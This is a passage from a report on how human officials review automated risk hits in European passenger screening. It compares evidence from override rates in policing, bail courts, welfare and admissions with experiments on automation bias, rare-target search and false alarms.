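For database hits, some of this could be measured with data the police already hold. On selected routes, the German Federal Police separately receive arriving passengers' passport details and check them against alerts. In 2025 they checked about 26.7 million records and got 20,161 hits on people and 5,561 on objects. Passport details are much more reliable than booking data. Suppose a reviewer discards the hit on Daniel Novak because his booking has no date of birth, and the passport check then identifies him as the wanted man. Comparing the two systems would reveal the mistake. By doing this for a year, the unit could count the wanted people on those routes whose hits its reviewers had discarded, and those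 the booking check had failed to flag.

The totals can't be compared directly, because the police choose those routes for their risk. The method also doesn't help with patterns. A courier whom a reviewer wrongly clears has a valid passport and no alert against him, so unless customs happen to open his suitcase, he is counted as a false positive.

### What an inspector found in Canada

Canada's National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA) examined the Canada Border Services Agency's air passenger targeting by opening individual files and asking why officials decided as they did. It looked at both the scenarios, the Canadian counterpart of pre-determined criteria, and the officers who pick out passengers by reading flight lists.

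NSIRA found that the scenarios used passenger data for purposes that the Customs Act allows. It could not confirm the same of every decision to single out a passenger, because the border agency didn't document its choices well enough. The agency had also not consistently shown why the features it relied on indicated a particular threat. Where that link was weak, NSIRA saw a risk of discrimination, since the features can include age, sex and national origin. Officers' training and instructions were not detailed enough to help them recognise that risk, and the agency didn't collect the data needed to detect it.

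NSIRA found that in some cases neither it nor the agency could know whether officers had chosen the wrong passengers. It did not establish that they had, or how often. An officer may have had an excellent reason for selecting a passenger, but if he didn't write it down, a later inspector can see only that he made the selection. The CJEU's documentation duty should prevent this in Europe.

The EU and the United States jointly evaluate their PNR agreement. These evaluations rely largely on questionnaires and meetings between officials, so they are better suited to checking whether rules and procedures exist than to testing whether a reviewer judged a particular passenger correctly.

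### When disagreeing takes more work than agreeing

Two cases from visa and immigration offices concern how the computer system influences the official who uses it, which neither totals nor written rules capture well.

The British Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend which case caseworkers should take up next and what action to take. The campaign group Privacy International obtained documents about the tool through freedom of information requests, and The Guardian reported on them in November 2024. Officials could accept a recommendation by clicking a button and confirming that the other records were up to date, but to reject one they had to tick boxes and write an explanation. Privacy International argued that this would lead to rubber-stamping because agreeing was much easier.

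Home Office officials replied that IPIC is a rules-based tool for organising work, and that a caseworker reviews every recommendation on its individual merits. The department declined to comment on whether the design favoured acceptance.

The officials' description may well be accurate, but it doesn't answer the objection. A caseworker with a duty to weigh each recommendation can still have 20 cases left late in the afternoon and find that rejecting a recommendation means writing a paragraph, while accepting it takes one click. The documents don't show how often this happened. To establish that, the Home Office would have to publish how many recommendations officials rejected and have someone re-examine a sample of those they accepted.

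An office that requires written reasons when an official overrides a program should also require them when the official confirms a traveller as a risk. Reasons for overrides help others find the program's mistakes, but a traveller wrongly confirmed as a risk needs a record of the official's reasons at least as much as one who was cleared.

The Dutch foreign ministry's visa profile influences the reviewer at an earlier stage. In April 2023, the newspaper NRC and the newsroom Lighthouse Reports reported that the ministry had for years used an algorithm to sort applicants for short-stay visas by risk, with nationality, sex and age among the features. High-risk applications went to an "intensive" track, where officials examined them more closely and applicants could wait longer. The ministry's own data protection officer had urged it to stop this profiling. The ministry replied that the algorithm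 doesn't decide on visas and that an official assesses each application.

An official who receives a file on the intensive track knows that the system has rated the applicant a risk, and is expected to look harder. She will ask for more documents and find more gaps in them. An applicant on the fast track may have the same gaps, but nobody looks for them. A higher refusal rate on the intensive track would therefore not prove that the profile was right, although it would look like proof in the ministry's statistics. To test the profile, the ministry would have to send some randomly chosen low-risk applications to the intensive track without telling the officials which ones they were.

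ETIAS will combine both problems, because hits under its screening rules will determine which applications reach an official, who will know there was a hit. The ETIAS Regulation sets up an independent Fundamental Rights Guidance Board, with members from Frontex's fundamental rights office and consultative forum, the EU's data protection bodies and the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights. The board appraises how the processing of applications and the screening rules affect privacy, data protection and non-discrimination, and sends recommendations to the board that advises on the risk indicators. It can only advise, but it must publish an annual report. That report will be of little use unless National Units record separately, from the first day, how many hits on risk indicators their officials override. The German unit still doesn't publish a separate figure of this kind for its patterns.

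## How officials in other public agencies treat risk scores

Researchers have looked more closely at how officials in other public agencies handle risk scores than at how reviewers check travellers. They usually measure the override rate, the share of a program's results that officials change. Spanish police change about 5% of their risk scores for victims of domestic violence, while the median judge in Kentucky rejected about two-thirds of the recommendations to release a defendant without money bail. These rates alone don't show that the police approve scores blindly or that the judges think for themselves.

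### Scores that officials seldom change

Spanish police use a program called VioGén when a woman reports violence by a partner or former partner. An officer works through a list of yes-or-no questions with her, such as whether the man used a weapon, and the program estimates the risk that he will attack her again. Her protection depends on the result. At the lowest risk levels, officers occasionally and discreetly check on her, while at the highest they give her an alarm button, according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*.

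Officers using VioGén, Spain's domestic violence risk system, may depart from its score if the evidence warrants it, but they leave it unchanged about 95% of the time. *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), by the algorithm-auditing group Eticas, takes this figure from a 2014 study and concludes that officers are leaving the decision to the system. The New York Times found the same rate a decade later, according to The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025).

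That may be true, but a low override rate doesn't prove it. Suppose the program assesses 1,000 women and scores 50 of them wrongly. One team of officers changes exactly those 50 scores, while another changes 50 scores that were right. Both teams have an override rate of 5%, but the first leaves no errors and the second leaves 100.

The override rate may also understate the officers' influence, because they fill in the questionnaire. An officer who fears for a woman's life can interpret an unclear answer in a way that raises her score, and the records won't show an override.

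Both accepting and changing a score can go badly wrong. In 2022 VioGén rated Lobna Hemid, a woman in Madrid, as low risk. The police accepted the rating and gave her no further protection, and her husband killed her seven weeks later, according to The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024). Del Pozo Pérez (2023) describes an earlier case in which the program also rated a woman as low risk, but officers lowered the rating to "not appreciated" without further inquiries. In the statistics, that careless change would count as independent judgement. A Spanish court ruled against the interior ministry in 2020 for failing to protect the woman properly.

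VioGén-2 replaced the previous version of VioGén from 30 June 2025, under the Ministerio del Interior's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025). It abolishes the "not appreciated" level, according to El Periódico de Ceuta's *Incremento en la protección policial a madres víctimas de violencia de género*.

By January 2025 the police had made more than 7.1 million assessments, so an override rate of 5% would mean about 350,000 changed scores. It would be hard to find out how many of those changes were right, because if an officer raises a score and no attack follows, the resulting patrols may have prevented an attack or the woman may never have been in danger.

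Staff at employment offices in Poland changed automated profiles even less often. From 2014 to 2019, a program sorted unemployed people into three profiles using their registration details and an interview, and the profile determined what help they could get. Staff could change the profile but did so in fewer than one case in a hundred. As with the Dutch visa profile, it is hard to tell from the outcomes whether they should have changed more, because someone with a pessimistic profile may stay out of work for lack of help.

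### What call workers noticed when the scores were wrong

Overrides are easier to judge when someone knows which scores were wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a software fault made it possible to identify the wrong scores. Call workers at the hotline decide whether a report of abuse or neglect needs an investigation.

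From August 2016 the workers saw a score from 1 to 20, which a program calculated from government records on the family. If the predicted risk that a child would have to leave home reached 18, the screen also showed a "mandatory" label. The worker then needed a supervisor's approval to close the report without an investigation.

Because of the fault, some database queries returned zeros when the program calculated a score, so a family with three earlier investigations might have been counted as having none. The researchers compared the scores workers had seen with those the program should have shown. Most of the wrong scores were close to the correct ones, but some were far off. The study covered 11,802 reports from before and after the program's introduction, and excluded those the county was legally required to investigate.

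Workers overrode the mandatory label and did not investigate in 34% of all labelled reports and 43% of those labelled by mistake, even though each override needed a supervisor's approval.

They did much better when the score was too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. When a report should have carried the mandatory label, they were about as likely to investigate it whatever score they saw, even if that score was more than 12 points too low.

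The corrected score is also only a prediction, so agreeing with it doesn't prove that the workers were right. The investigations provide some separate evidence. Among the families they visited in the same band of scores, social workers offered services to more than half of those whose score had been too low, and to 15% of the others. They did not visit the families whose reports the call workers had closed.

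The workers could notice errors because the fault affected the score but not the records system. A worker who opened the family's file would still find the three earlier investigations. She had also heard the call, which gave her information the program lacked. The workers had done the job before the score existed, so they knew how to read the records without it. De-Arteaga and colleagues think all of this helped, but they were studying past decisions, so they couldn't test each factor separately.

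The program gave no reasons for its scores. If it had, a worker might have noticed the fault, because she would have seen a zero where she expected a three. But the reasons might also have persuaded her that she didn't need to open the file.

The call workers corrected scores that were too low well, but they clearly corrected scores that were too high only in the highest band. The second finding matters more for traveller screening, because a hit on an innocent passenger corresponds to a score that is too high. The program doesn't flag passengers whose scores are too low, so no reviewer sees them.

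### High override rates in American courts

In Kentucky, a judge often decides on bail within a few minutes, after a court employee describes the case over the telephone. A state law that took effect in June 2011 required the employee to include the defendant's risk level and recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. To override the recommendation, a judge only had to give a brief reason such as "flight risk" (Albright, 2025, *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*).

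Stevenson and Doleac (2018) found that the median judge followed the recommendation for only 37% of these defendants. Some judges followed it for more than 70%, and others almost never did. The share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released before trial, including those who paid bail, rose from 63% to 67%, then fell below its earlier level within a couple of years.

Albright shows that the program did influence these judges. Most had already been using the risk levels before the law added recommendations, so she could estimate the effect of the recommendations separately. She compared defendants just below the cut-off for high risk, who got the recommendation, with those just above it, before and after the change. The recommendation alone made judges 30% to 40% more likely to release borderline defendants without money bail. Before the law, judges had granted such release in only 32%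 of cases, so even a 50% increase would leave them rejecting more than half of the recommendations.

Albright's explanation is that a recommendation reduces the judge's share of the blame. If a released defendant commits a crime, the judge can point out that the state recommended release. At a border, the same incentive would favour confirming hits. The program flags travellers as suspicious but never recommends clearing them, so a reviewer who clears a courier can't share the blame in this way.

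The total override rate can also hide unequal treatment. Albright (2023), an earlier version of the same study, found that the recommendations widened the gap in lenient bail between Black and white defendants with identical scores. Stevenson told The Intercept (2020) that judges treated "moderate" as low risk for white defendants and as a sign of higher risk for Black ones. By contrast, *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of Allegheny County in which workers' judgement reduced the gap between Black and white children from 20% under the program alone to 9%.

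An agency can also lower its override rate by changing what its tool recommends. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) officers use a risk tool when deciding whether to detain or release immigrants. After ICE removed the tool's recommendations to release people, the release rate fell by half, according to a 2024 study by Hausman that Albright cites. ICE changed the risk predictions at the same time, so removing the recommendations may not explain the whole drop. After the change, detaining someone the tool would previously have recommended releasing would no longer count as an override.

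### Judges with similar override rates and different results

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) provides the clearest evidence that an override rate is a poor measure of quality. It examined 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided between 2016 and 2020 in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. The judges saw a written report with two risk scores, the factors behind them and a recommendation to release or detain. The report also contained information that the algorithm didn't use, such as details of the charges and any special concerns that a court officer had noted. Judges generally decided from this report before the hearing, much as a passenger reviewer works from a booking.

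Judges overrode 12% of the program's recommendations to release defendants and 54% of its recommendations to detain them, or 18% overall. To measure the quality of these overrides, the researchers compared each judge with the program at the same release rate, counting how many released defendants missed court or were arrested again. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the program, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random.

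The stronger and weaker judges overrode the program at similar rates and for defendants who looked similar in the data, so a court manager could not have told the two groups apart by counting overrides. They differed in how they used information the program lacked. In a survey, the weaker judges attached far more importance to demographic factors such as race, and the stronger judges to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources. The weaker judges also gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, and became stricter after hearing an unrelated case in which a released defendant faced a serious violent charge.

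Officials can override recommendations less often without making better decisions. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote, but misconduct by defendants hardly changed.

The quality of overrides is hard to measure because nobody learns what a detained person would have done if released, whereas a judge and her critics can see the mistake when someone she released commits a crime. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk scores in courts, calls this the selective label problem. Researchers can't simply assume that detained people would have behaved like released people with the same score, because the judge may have detained them for reasons that the score leaves out.

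Even a modest amount of missing information can make a comparison useless. In the mid-Atlantic city, 83% of defendants left jail before trial, so outcomes were missing for only 17%. But the share of judges who did worse than the program could be anywhere from 0% to 98%, depending on whether one assumes that all or none of the detained defendants would have behaved well if released.

Angelova and colleagues got round the problem as follows:

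1. The court assigned cases to judges more or less at random within each shift, so each judge dealt with a similar mix of defendants.
2. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given risk score. Their cases show roughly how often people in that group miss court or face a new arrest when almost all of them go free.
3. From the pattern across all the judges, the researchers estimated what would have happened if everyone below that score had gone free.
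4. They repeated this for different scores, which let them compare each judge with a program that released the same share of defendants.

The third step relies on extrapolation, though several versions of the calculation gave similar results. The comparison also assumes that judges aim only to prevent missed court dates and new arrests, as the law in that city requires.

In *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment Instruments More Often?*, Anwar, Engberg and colleagues (2024) compared judges who usually followed recommendations to release defendants with judges who seldom did. The first group freed more than three times as many defendants, but the reoffending rate among all defendants assigned to each group, whether released or jailed, was the same. Jailing more people should have left fewer able to reoffend, so the equal rates suggest that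 the stricter judges' overrides did little for public safety.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also describe the first randomised field trial of risk scores in court, in which human judgement did better. Judges saw the score in some cases but not in others. They followed about 70% of the recommendations, and seeing the score made no significant difference to their error rates. The program's recommendations would have caused more errors than the judges made on their own, mainly by imposing cash bail on too many people. The judges might well have made worse decisions if they had overridden the program less often, so the right override rate also depends on how good the program is.

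### Two scores for the same applicant

An official can agree with a program without being influenced by it, because both may reach the same answer independently. Lee and colleagues tested for influence at a selective American university in 2022. They trained two models on past admissions decisions, one on a single year of applications and the other on two. The models were about equally accurate, but they gave 73% of the 19,545 applicants different scores on a scale from 1 to 10. Admissions officers saw only one of each applicant's two scores, chosen at random.

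Officers at the university admitted far more applicants with high scores than with low ones. But when an applicant had two different scores, showing officers the higher one raised the chance of admission by only 0.42 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. The officers seem to have favoured many of the same people as the models for their own reasons, as would be expected, since the models were trained on the university's earlier decisions.

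The result is a little less reassuring than it looks. The experiment could rule out only effects larger than roughly one percentage point. Only about 4% of the applicants with two different scores got in, so an effect of that size would still change an applicant's chances by about a quarter. The two scores usually differed by only one or two steps, so Lee and colleagues can't tell whether the officers ignored the scores altogether or sensibly disregarded small differences. Every officer also saw some score, so the experiment doesn't show how they would have decided without one.

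The university used the scores mainly to help admissions officers decide which applications to read first. No score automatically admitted or rejected anyone, and officers also had essays and letters of recommendation. A traveller's hit has more influence from the start, because without it no reviewer would open the file.

### How far these settings resemble a border

| Setting | Similarity to traveller screening | Main difference |
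|---|---|---|
| Domestic violence in Spain | Police act on a risk level | Officers talk to the woman, and accepting the score usually means less protection |
| Employment offices in Poland | Staff deal with many routine cases | The unemployed person is present and wants help |
| Child-welfare hotline | Workers decide whether to start an investigation | They hear a caller and can open detailed family records |
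| Immigration detention in the US | Officers decide what happens to foreign nationals | The decision is about detention, not whether to check a traveller |
| Bail courts | Judges assess risk quickly from limited information | Police have already arrested the defendant |
| College admissions | Officers assess a written application, as in ETIAS | Applicants compete for places, and there is no objectively correct choice |

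Real targets are also rarer in passenger screening. In the mid-Atlantic city, about one released defendant in six missed court or faced a new arrest, whereas most pattern hits are likely to be false. An override rate that would look reckless in a bail court could therefore be too low in a passenger information unit.

The two European systems also differ in whose outcomes are missing. As with detention before trial, nobody learns whether a refused ETIAS applicant's visit would have caused harm, because the applicant stays at home. With PNR hits, outcomes are mostly missing for the people whom reviewers clear, because customs officers normally have no reason to search them.

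Even a known outcome may not show whether the reviewer acted properly. If a passenger she cleared turns out to be a courier, she may still have been right to find no reasonable suspicion on the information she had.

A passenger information unit could adapt the method from the bail study by assigning pattern hits to reviewers at random. If some reviewers forwarded nearly every hit for a search, the unit could use the results to estimate how many hits were real couriers, and how many of those the other reviewers had wrongly cleared. But it would need many years of results to compare individual reviewers, because each would see so few couriers. Germany's patterns produced 4,615 cases in 2025. If one in a hundred concerned a real courier, that would be about 46 a year among the unit's roughly 100 officials.

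## Experiments on whether people notice a machine's mistakes

Unlike a passenger information unit, researchers in an experiment know the right answer in advance, so they can have the machine give a wrong one and count how many people notice. The experiments are somewhat less realistic, because participants have mostly been students, volunteers, cadets or professionals doing a simplified task, and none of the experiments below used real hits on travellers.

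### The flight simulator experiment of 1999

The idea of automation bias comes from research on aircraft cockpits in the 1990s. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports the experiment that made the idea widely known. It compared people flying a simulated aircraft with and without a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions. The participants were 80 student volunteers on a basic simulator, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). The computer was very reliable but not perfect, and the students who had it did worse at monitoring than those who had only the instruments.

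The aided students made two kinds of mistake. They overlooked problems that the computer hadn't pointed out (errors of omission), and they followed wrong recommendations although the instruments contradicted them (errors of commission). But *Automation*, a related study, found that participants performed modestly better with an aid on the events that the aid handled correctly.

A reviewer of hits can make only the second kind of mistake, because she never sees the passengers the program misses. Her job is also harder than the students', because they could have found the right answer by looking at a gauge, whereas nothing in Paulo Reis's booking record shows whether he is a courier.

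### How often wrong advice changes a right answer

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of computer-assisted pathology, describes a measure of automation bias that counts only cases where a person first judged correctly and then switched to the machine's wrong answer. This excludes mistakes people would have made alone. The study also notes that researchers disagree about whether time pressure makes automation bias worse, so it would be a mistake to attribute every wrong confirmation to a lack of time.

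Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, showed 9,000 adults in nine countries pictures of aircraft and asked whether each belonged to their own military or an enemy's. Participants had seven or ten seconds per picture. In most rounds they then received advice from a supposed AI program or human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers made the advice right or wrong at random and recorded people's answers before and after it.

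Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. After advice from the AI, people with a moderate background in AI changed their answer most often, about 25% of the time, compared with 20% for those with the least background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But their measure counted every change, including changes from a wrong answer to a right one, so it doesn't show how often the advice misled people.

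A follow-up study, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), analysed responses to right and wrong advice separately. It compared 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point, who did the same task in May 2025, with 702 people from the earlier survey who were no older than 25 and had attended university. On the easier pictures, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide, the cadets switched to the AI's wrong answer in about 8% of cases and the young civilians in about 18%, after adjusting for differences in age, sex, skill and attitudes to AI.

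The researchers think the academy's training may explain the difference, though they didn't test this. The cadets were also much better at the task, having identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly. The civilians identified 52%, hardly better than guessing between two answers, and a person who is guessing has little reason to stand by her first answer. The adjustment for skill should have removed some of this effect, but it relied on only five practice pictures. The two surveys were also three years apart, and many people got used to AI in that time.

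In both experiments, participants made up their minds before they saw the advice, which is an important difference from a border office. A reviewer there normally knows from the start that the program has flagged the passenger, so she has no earlier answer to defend.

An automated aid can mislead people and still reduce their mistakes overall. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a 2023 study in which 40 clinicians looked for torn ligaments in knee scans. With AI, their accuracy rose from 87.2% to 96.4%. Automation bias accounted for almost half of the remaining mistakes, or fewer than two scans in 100. The clinicians did well partly because the AI was usually right, which can't be assumed of a program that looks for something as rare as a drug courier.

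### Experts, effort and the conditions of the test

Much of the evidence for automation bias comes from people with little at stake. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that didn't. Those four all used experts on tasks like those in their own jobs. When the bias did appear among experts doing such tasks, it was much weaker. Several of the other studies recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, who are paid small sums for short online tasks and therefore want to finish quickly.

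This is encouraging for border offices, whose reviewers are professionals. But an official who has to clear 30 hits before three aircraft land also wants to finish quickly, so her expertise may not stop her from missing the machine's mistakes if the office rewards speed.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on AI risks, describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions for labelling data. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if the correction took more work, or if they had a favourable attitude to AI. The British caseworkers faced much the same choice, because they had to write an explanation to reject a recommendation but could accept one with a click. Officials might make more effort when a traveller's liberty is at stake, since labelling data has few consequences for anyone. The experiment still supports Privacy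 International's concern about the design of the form.

### Advice that fits a stereotype

An official may accept some of a machine's mistakes and reject others. In 2019 the computer scientists Ben Green and Yiling Chen had Mechanical Turk workers judge the risk posed by criminal defendants, with or without a computer's risk score. Workers who saw a score were more likely to predict a higher risk for Black defendants, according to *Do I Look Like a Criminal?* (2020). The paper describes the evidence from such experiments as mixed, because another experiment found that race made no difference to people's predictions. The Mechanical Turk workers knew far less about crime than a police reviewer, and their answers did not affect whether anyone went to prison.

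The public administration researchers Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested this selective adherence more directly. In experiments published in 2023, they showed people in the Netherlands a prediction of a teacher's performance alongside other evidence that contradicted it. Participants who believed an algorithm had made the prediction were no more inclined to follow it than those who believed a human expert had, so the researchers found no automation bias.

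A second experiment varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants followed a prediction of poor performance more readily when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Again, it made no significant difference whether the advice came from an algorithm or a person, so replacing the program with a human colleague would not have solved the problem.

The researchers then repeated the design with 1,345 Dutch civil servants and found no selective adherence. They ran this experiment shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authorities had wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud with the help of a discriminatory algorithm. They suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, the effect may fade, and it may never have reached officials in countries without such a scandal. Of the participants in these experiments,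 the civil servants also most resemble border reviewers, so the experiments as a whole give only moderate support to Thönnes and Vavoula's warning about selective adherence in passenger screening.

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, ran a larger test with professionals. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. In summer 2023, each made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals earned more if they picked applicants who had done well.

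One group decided without AI. A second had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had a "generic" AI that used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers told participants which kind they had, and warned the third group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate. Participants also saw how the AI had graded each characteristic.

The warning made no measurable difference. Participants followed the generic AI as readily as the fair one, but they didn't follow either much. Even when the AI's advice clearly favoured an applicant, they chose that person only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the result as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a program's advice, rather than automation bias.

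That small influence was enough to change who got the jobs and loans. Without AI, the professionals slightly favoured women. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and with the generic AI they discriminated against women instead. A discriminatory program can therefore do harm even when the rate of agreement with it is low, because a slight push in the same direction adds up across thousands of decisions.

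The participants' own preferences also affected their choices, by about the same amount with and without AI. A manager who preferred German applicants would seem to follow the AI selectively, but she would have chosen many of the same people without it. In the experiment with the teachers, by contrast, the stereotype changed how people treated the advice.

EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's account of the project, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it. That seems right for this design, but the professionals had a financial reason to follow the generic AI, which predicted performance slightly better than the fair one, and most of them would have earned more by always obeying it. They also compared two applicants, whereas a reviewer must decide whether there is enough evidence against one person. The law requires the reviewer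 to stop a discriminatory result even if it would catch offenders. In follow-up interviews, by contrast, professionals said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and they asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

### Checking faces that a computer has confused

Some of a machine's mistakes are hard to spot even when a reviewer looks for them. A face recognition experiment published in October 2026 measured this difficulty without the influence of the machine's advice. Face recognition software scores how similar two photographs are and declares a match if the score exceeds a threshold. A stricter threshold produces fewer false matches. Border authorities use such software to check travellers against passports and watchlists, and often ask an official to look at the result.

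In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition algorithm*, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) showed false matches from four commercial programs to 801 volunteers with no training in comparing faces. Each volunteer saw 12 pairs of photographs, in random order and without a time limit. Nine pairs showed two different people whom the program had wrongly matched, and three showed the same person on different days. The volunteers rated how certain they were, and the researchers counted "I am not sure" as "different people".

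The researchers sorted the false matches by the strictest threshold each could pass. At the loosest threshold, the software wrongly matched about one in 1,000 pairs of different people.

| Strictness of threshold, by false matches among pairs of different people | False matches that reviewers accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| From 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 8.5% | 1.81 |
| From 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | About 10% | 1.70 |
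| From 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million | 21% | 1.24 |

Untrained people still caught about 80% of the errors in the strictest range. But they missed more than twice as many as in the loosest one, because a strict threshold has already removed the pairs that look only roughly alike. The false matches that remain are near doubles. (The paper says at one point that detection fell by more than half. By its own figures, detection fell from about 91% to 79%, and it was the share of missed errors that more than doubled.)

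The last column, d′ ("d-prime"), measures how well someone can tell two kinds of case apart. The share of errors caught doesn't measure this on its own, because a reviewer who called every pair "different people" would catch every false match without looking at the photographs. So d′ also takes into account how often the reviewer correctly judges that two photographs show the same person.

Two photographs usually look more alike to a reviewer when they show the same person. But some strangers look very alike, and some people photograph differently from one day to the next, so the impressions of likeness from matching and non-matching pairs overlap. The d′ figure is the distance between the average impressions for the two kinds of pair, measured in standard deviations. At zero, the two ranges of impressions coincide and the reviewer can only guess. At 1.81, a reviewer who leaned towards neither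 answer would be right about 82% of the time, and at 1.24, about 73%.

The volunteers leaned towards rejecting matches. They recognised only 67% of the genuine pairs, so they rejected a third of the machine's correct matches. The design may have encouraged this, because nine of the 12 pairs were false. If the software correctly identified Daniel Novak from a watchlist photograph, a border reviewer with the same error rate would have about a one in three chance of letting him go. At a passport gate, she would wrongly doubt a third of the genuine passport holders whose matches she examined.

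Strict thresholds protect travellers much better than loose ones, even though reviewers catch a smaller share of the false matches that remain. These findings therefore don't justify loosening thresholds to help the reviewer. Suppose the software compares a million pairs of different people. At the loosest setting it produces about 1,000 false matches, and with these error rates, reviewers would accept roughly 90 of them. At a threshold of one in 100,000 it produces ten, and reviewers would accept two or three. These estimates slightly overstate reviewers' errors, because the researchers deliberately chose the most similar faces in each range.

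How well people noticed mistakes also depended on the program. In the strictest range, d′ varied from 1.06 to 1.44 across the four programs, although they were about equally accurate. An authority that buys software on accuracy alone could therefore end up with the program whose mistakes its officials are worst at spotting.

Real photographs are often poorer than those in the experiment, and trained examiners would probably do better than the volunteers. The volunteers also weren't shown the program's verdict, so the experiment doesn't measure automation bias. Officials who see that the software has reported a match might accept more of its errors.

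Something similar may happen with pre-determined criteria, which are applied to booking data rather than faces, but nobody has tested this. As a unit tightens a pattern, it stops flagging passengers who only vaguely resemble couriers. The innocent passengers it still flags are those whose bookings look most like a courier's, and they may be the hardest to clear. Germany's patterns flagged only about one passenger in 38,000 in 2025, so its reviewers may already have this problem.

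### When the target is rare

People also miss more targets when targets seldom appear. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed this in 2005 by having volunteers look for tools in cluttered images that roughly imitated X-rayed luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did.

In 2013 Wolfe and colleagues repeated the test with 125 newly trained American airport screeners, who searched simulated X-ray images of bags for weapons and other threats. The screeners also missed more threats when at most 5% of the bags contained one than when half did, so their training had not removed the effect.

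The main cause seems to be that people become more willing to decide that a bag contains no threat. They can still tell a threat from a harmless object about as well as before, so d′ stays roughly the same. In the face experiment, by contrast, stricter thresholds reduced d′. A reviewer of tightly drawn patterns could face both cases that are hard to tell apart and a queue in which nearly every passenger is innocent.

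A bag search takes a few seconds and has a definite answer, because a knife is either in the picture or not. Reading a booking takes longer and depends more on reasoning, so the 30% figure shouldn't be applied to passenger screening. But in the invented example of 80 true hits among about 10,000 false ones, targets are even rarer than in the 2005 experiment.

### When most alarms are false

Wolfe's participants searched without an alarm. In *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance*, Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger (2020) had 122 airport security screeners check simulated X-ray images with the help of alarms from a program that detects explosives, and varied how often the program was right.

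The screeners paid less attention to the alarms when a smaller share of them was true, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. When the program gave a false alarm for 20% of harmless bags and only three in ten alarms were true, screeners ignored about half of the true alarms on targets that were hard to see. The program helped most when it could distinguish explosives from harmless objects well and screeners found the task hard without it. It made little difference when they were already good at the task.

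The participants in this experiment do work closer to border control than those in the others. Even its least reliable alarms were right far more often than the hits in the invented example, of which fewer than one in 100 is true. However, screeners look at hundreds of bags and can often see for themselves that an alarm was false, whereas a PNR reviewer has only the booking and may never hear what customs found. She might therefore learn to distrust the program more slowly, or pick up that distrust from colleagues who tell her that the cash-payment pattern never leads to anything.

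### Accepting false hits and dismissing true ones

People trust machines too much in some experiments and too little in others. These results are consistent, because a reviewer who struggles to tell true hits from false ones will make both mistakes. She will send more innocent people to the police if she tends to confirm hits, and clear more couriers if she tends to dismiss them. Her experience of the machine affects which she tends to do. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of research in which people made more automation bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied.

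When most hits are false, a reviewer is more likely to make the wrong decision on a true hit than on a false one. In the invented example, a reviewer who behaved like the airport screeners might wrongly dismiss half of the 80 hits on couriers and wrongly confirm 5% of the 10,000 hits on innocent passengers.

The reviewer lets 40 couriers through and wrongly confirms 500 innocent people, and both errors are fair grounds for complaint. The second total is larger because there are so many more false hits. Her dismissals of couriers would outnumber her wrongful confirmations only if she confirmed fewer than 40 of the 10,000 false hits.

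A reviewer could still confirm hits she doubts because approval takes one click, because she needs a superior's consent to reject a hit, or because she fears blame for missing a courier. The experiment with screeners varied how reliable the alarms were but not these pressures.

The share of correct hits also differs between the two automated checks. A hit on a passport number is nearly always technically correct, so reviewers get used to confirming such hits and may also confirm one for a tourist who reported her passport lost and then found it. Pattern hits are more likely to be false, and reviewers may get used to dismissing them. If the same officials review both kinds, the habit of confirming passport hits could carry over to the few pattern hits in the queue, but no experiment has yet tested reviewers on such a mixture.

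## Experiments on how the review should be organised

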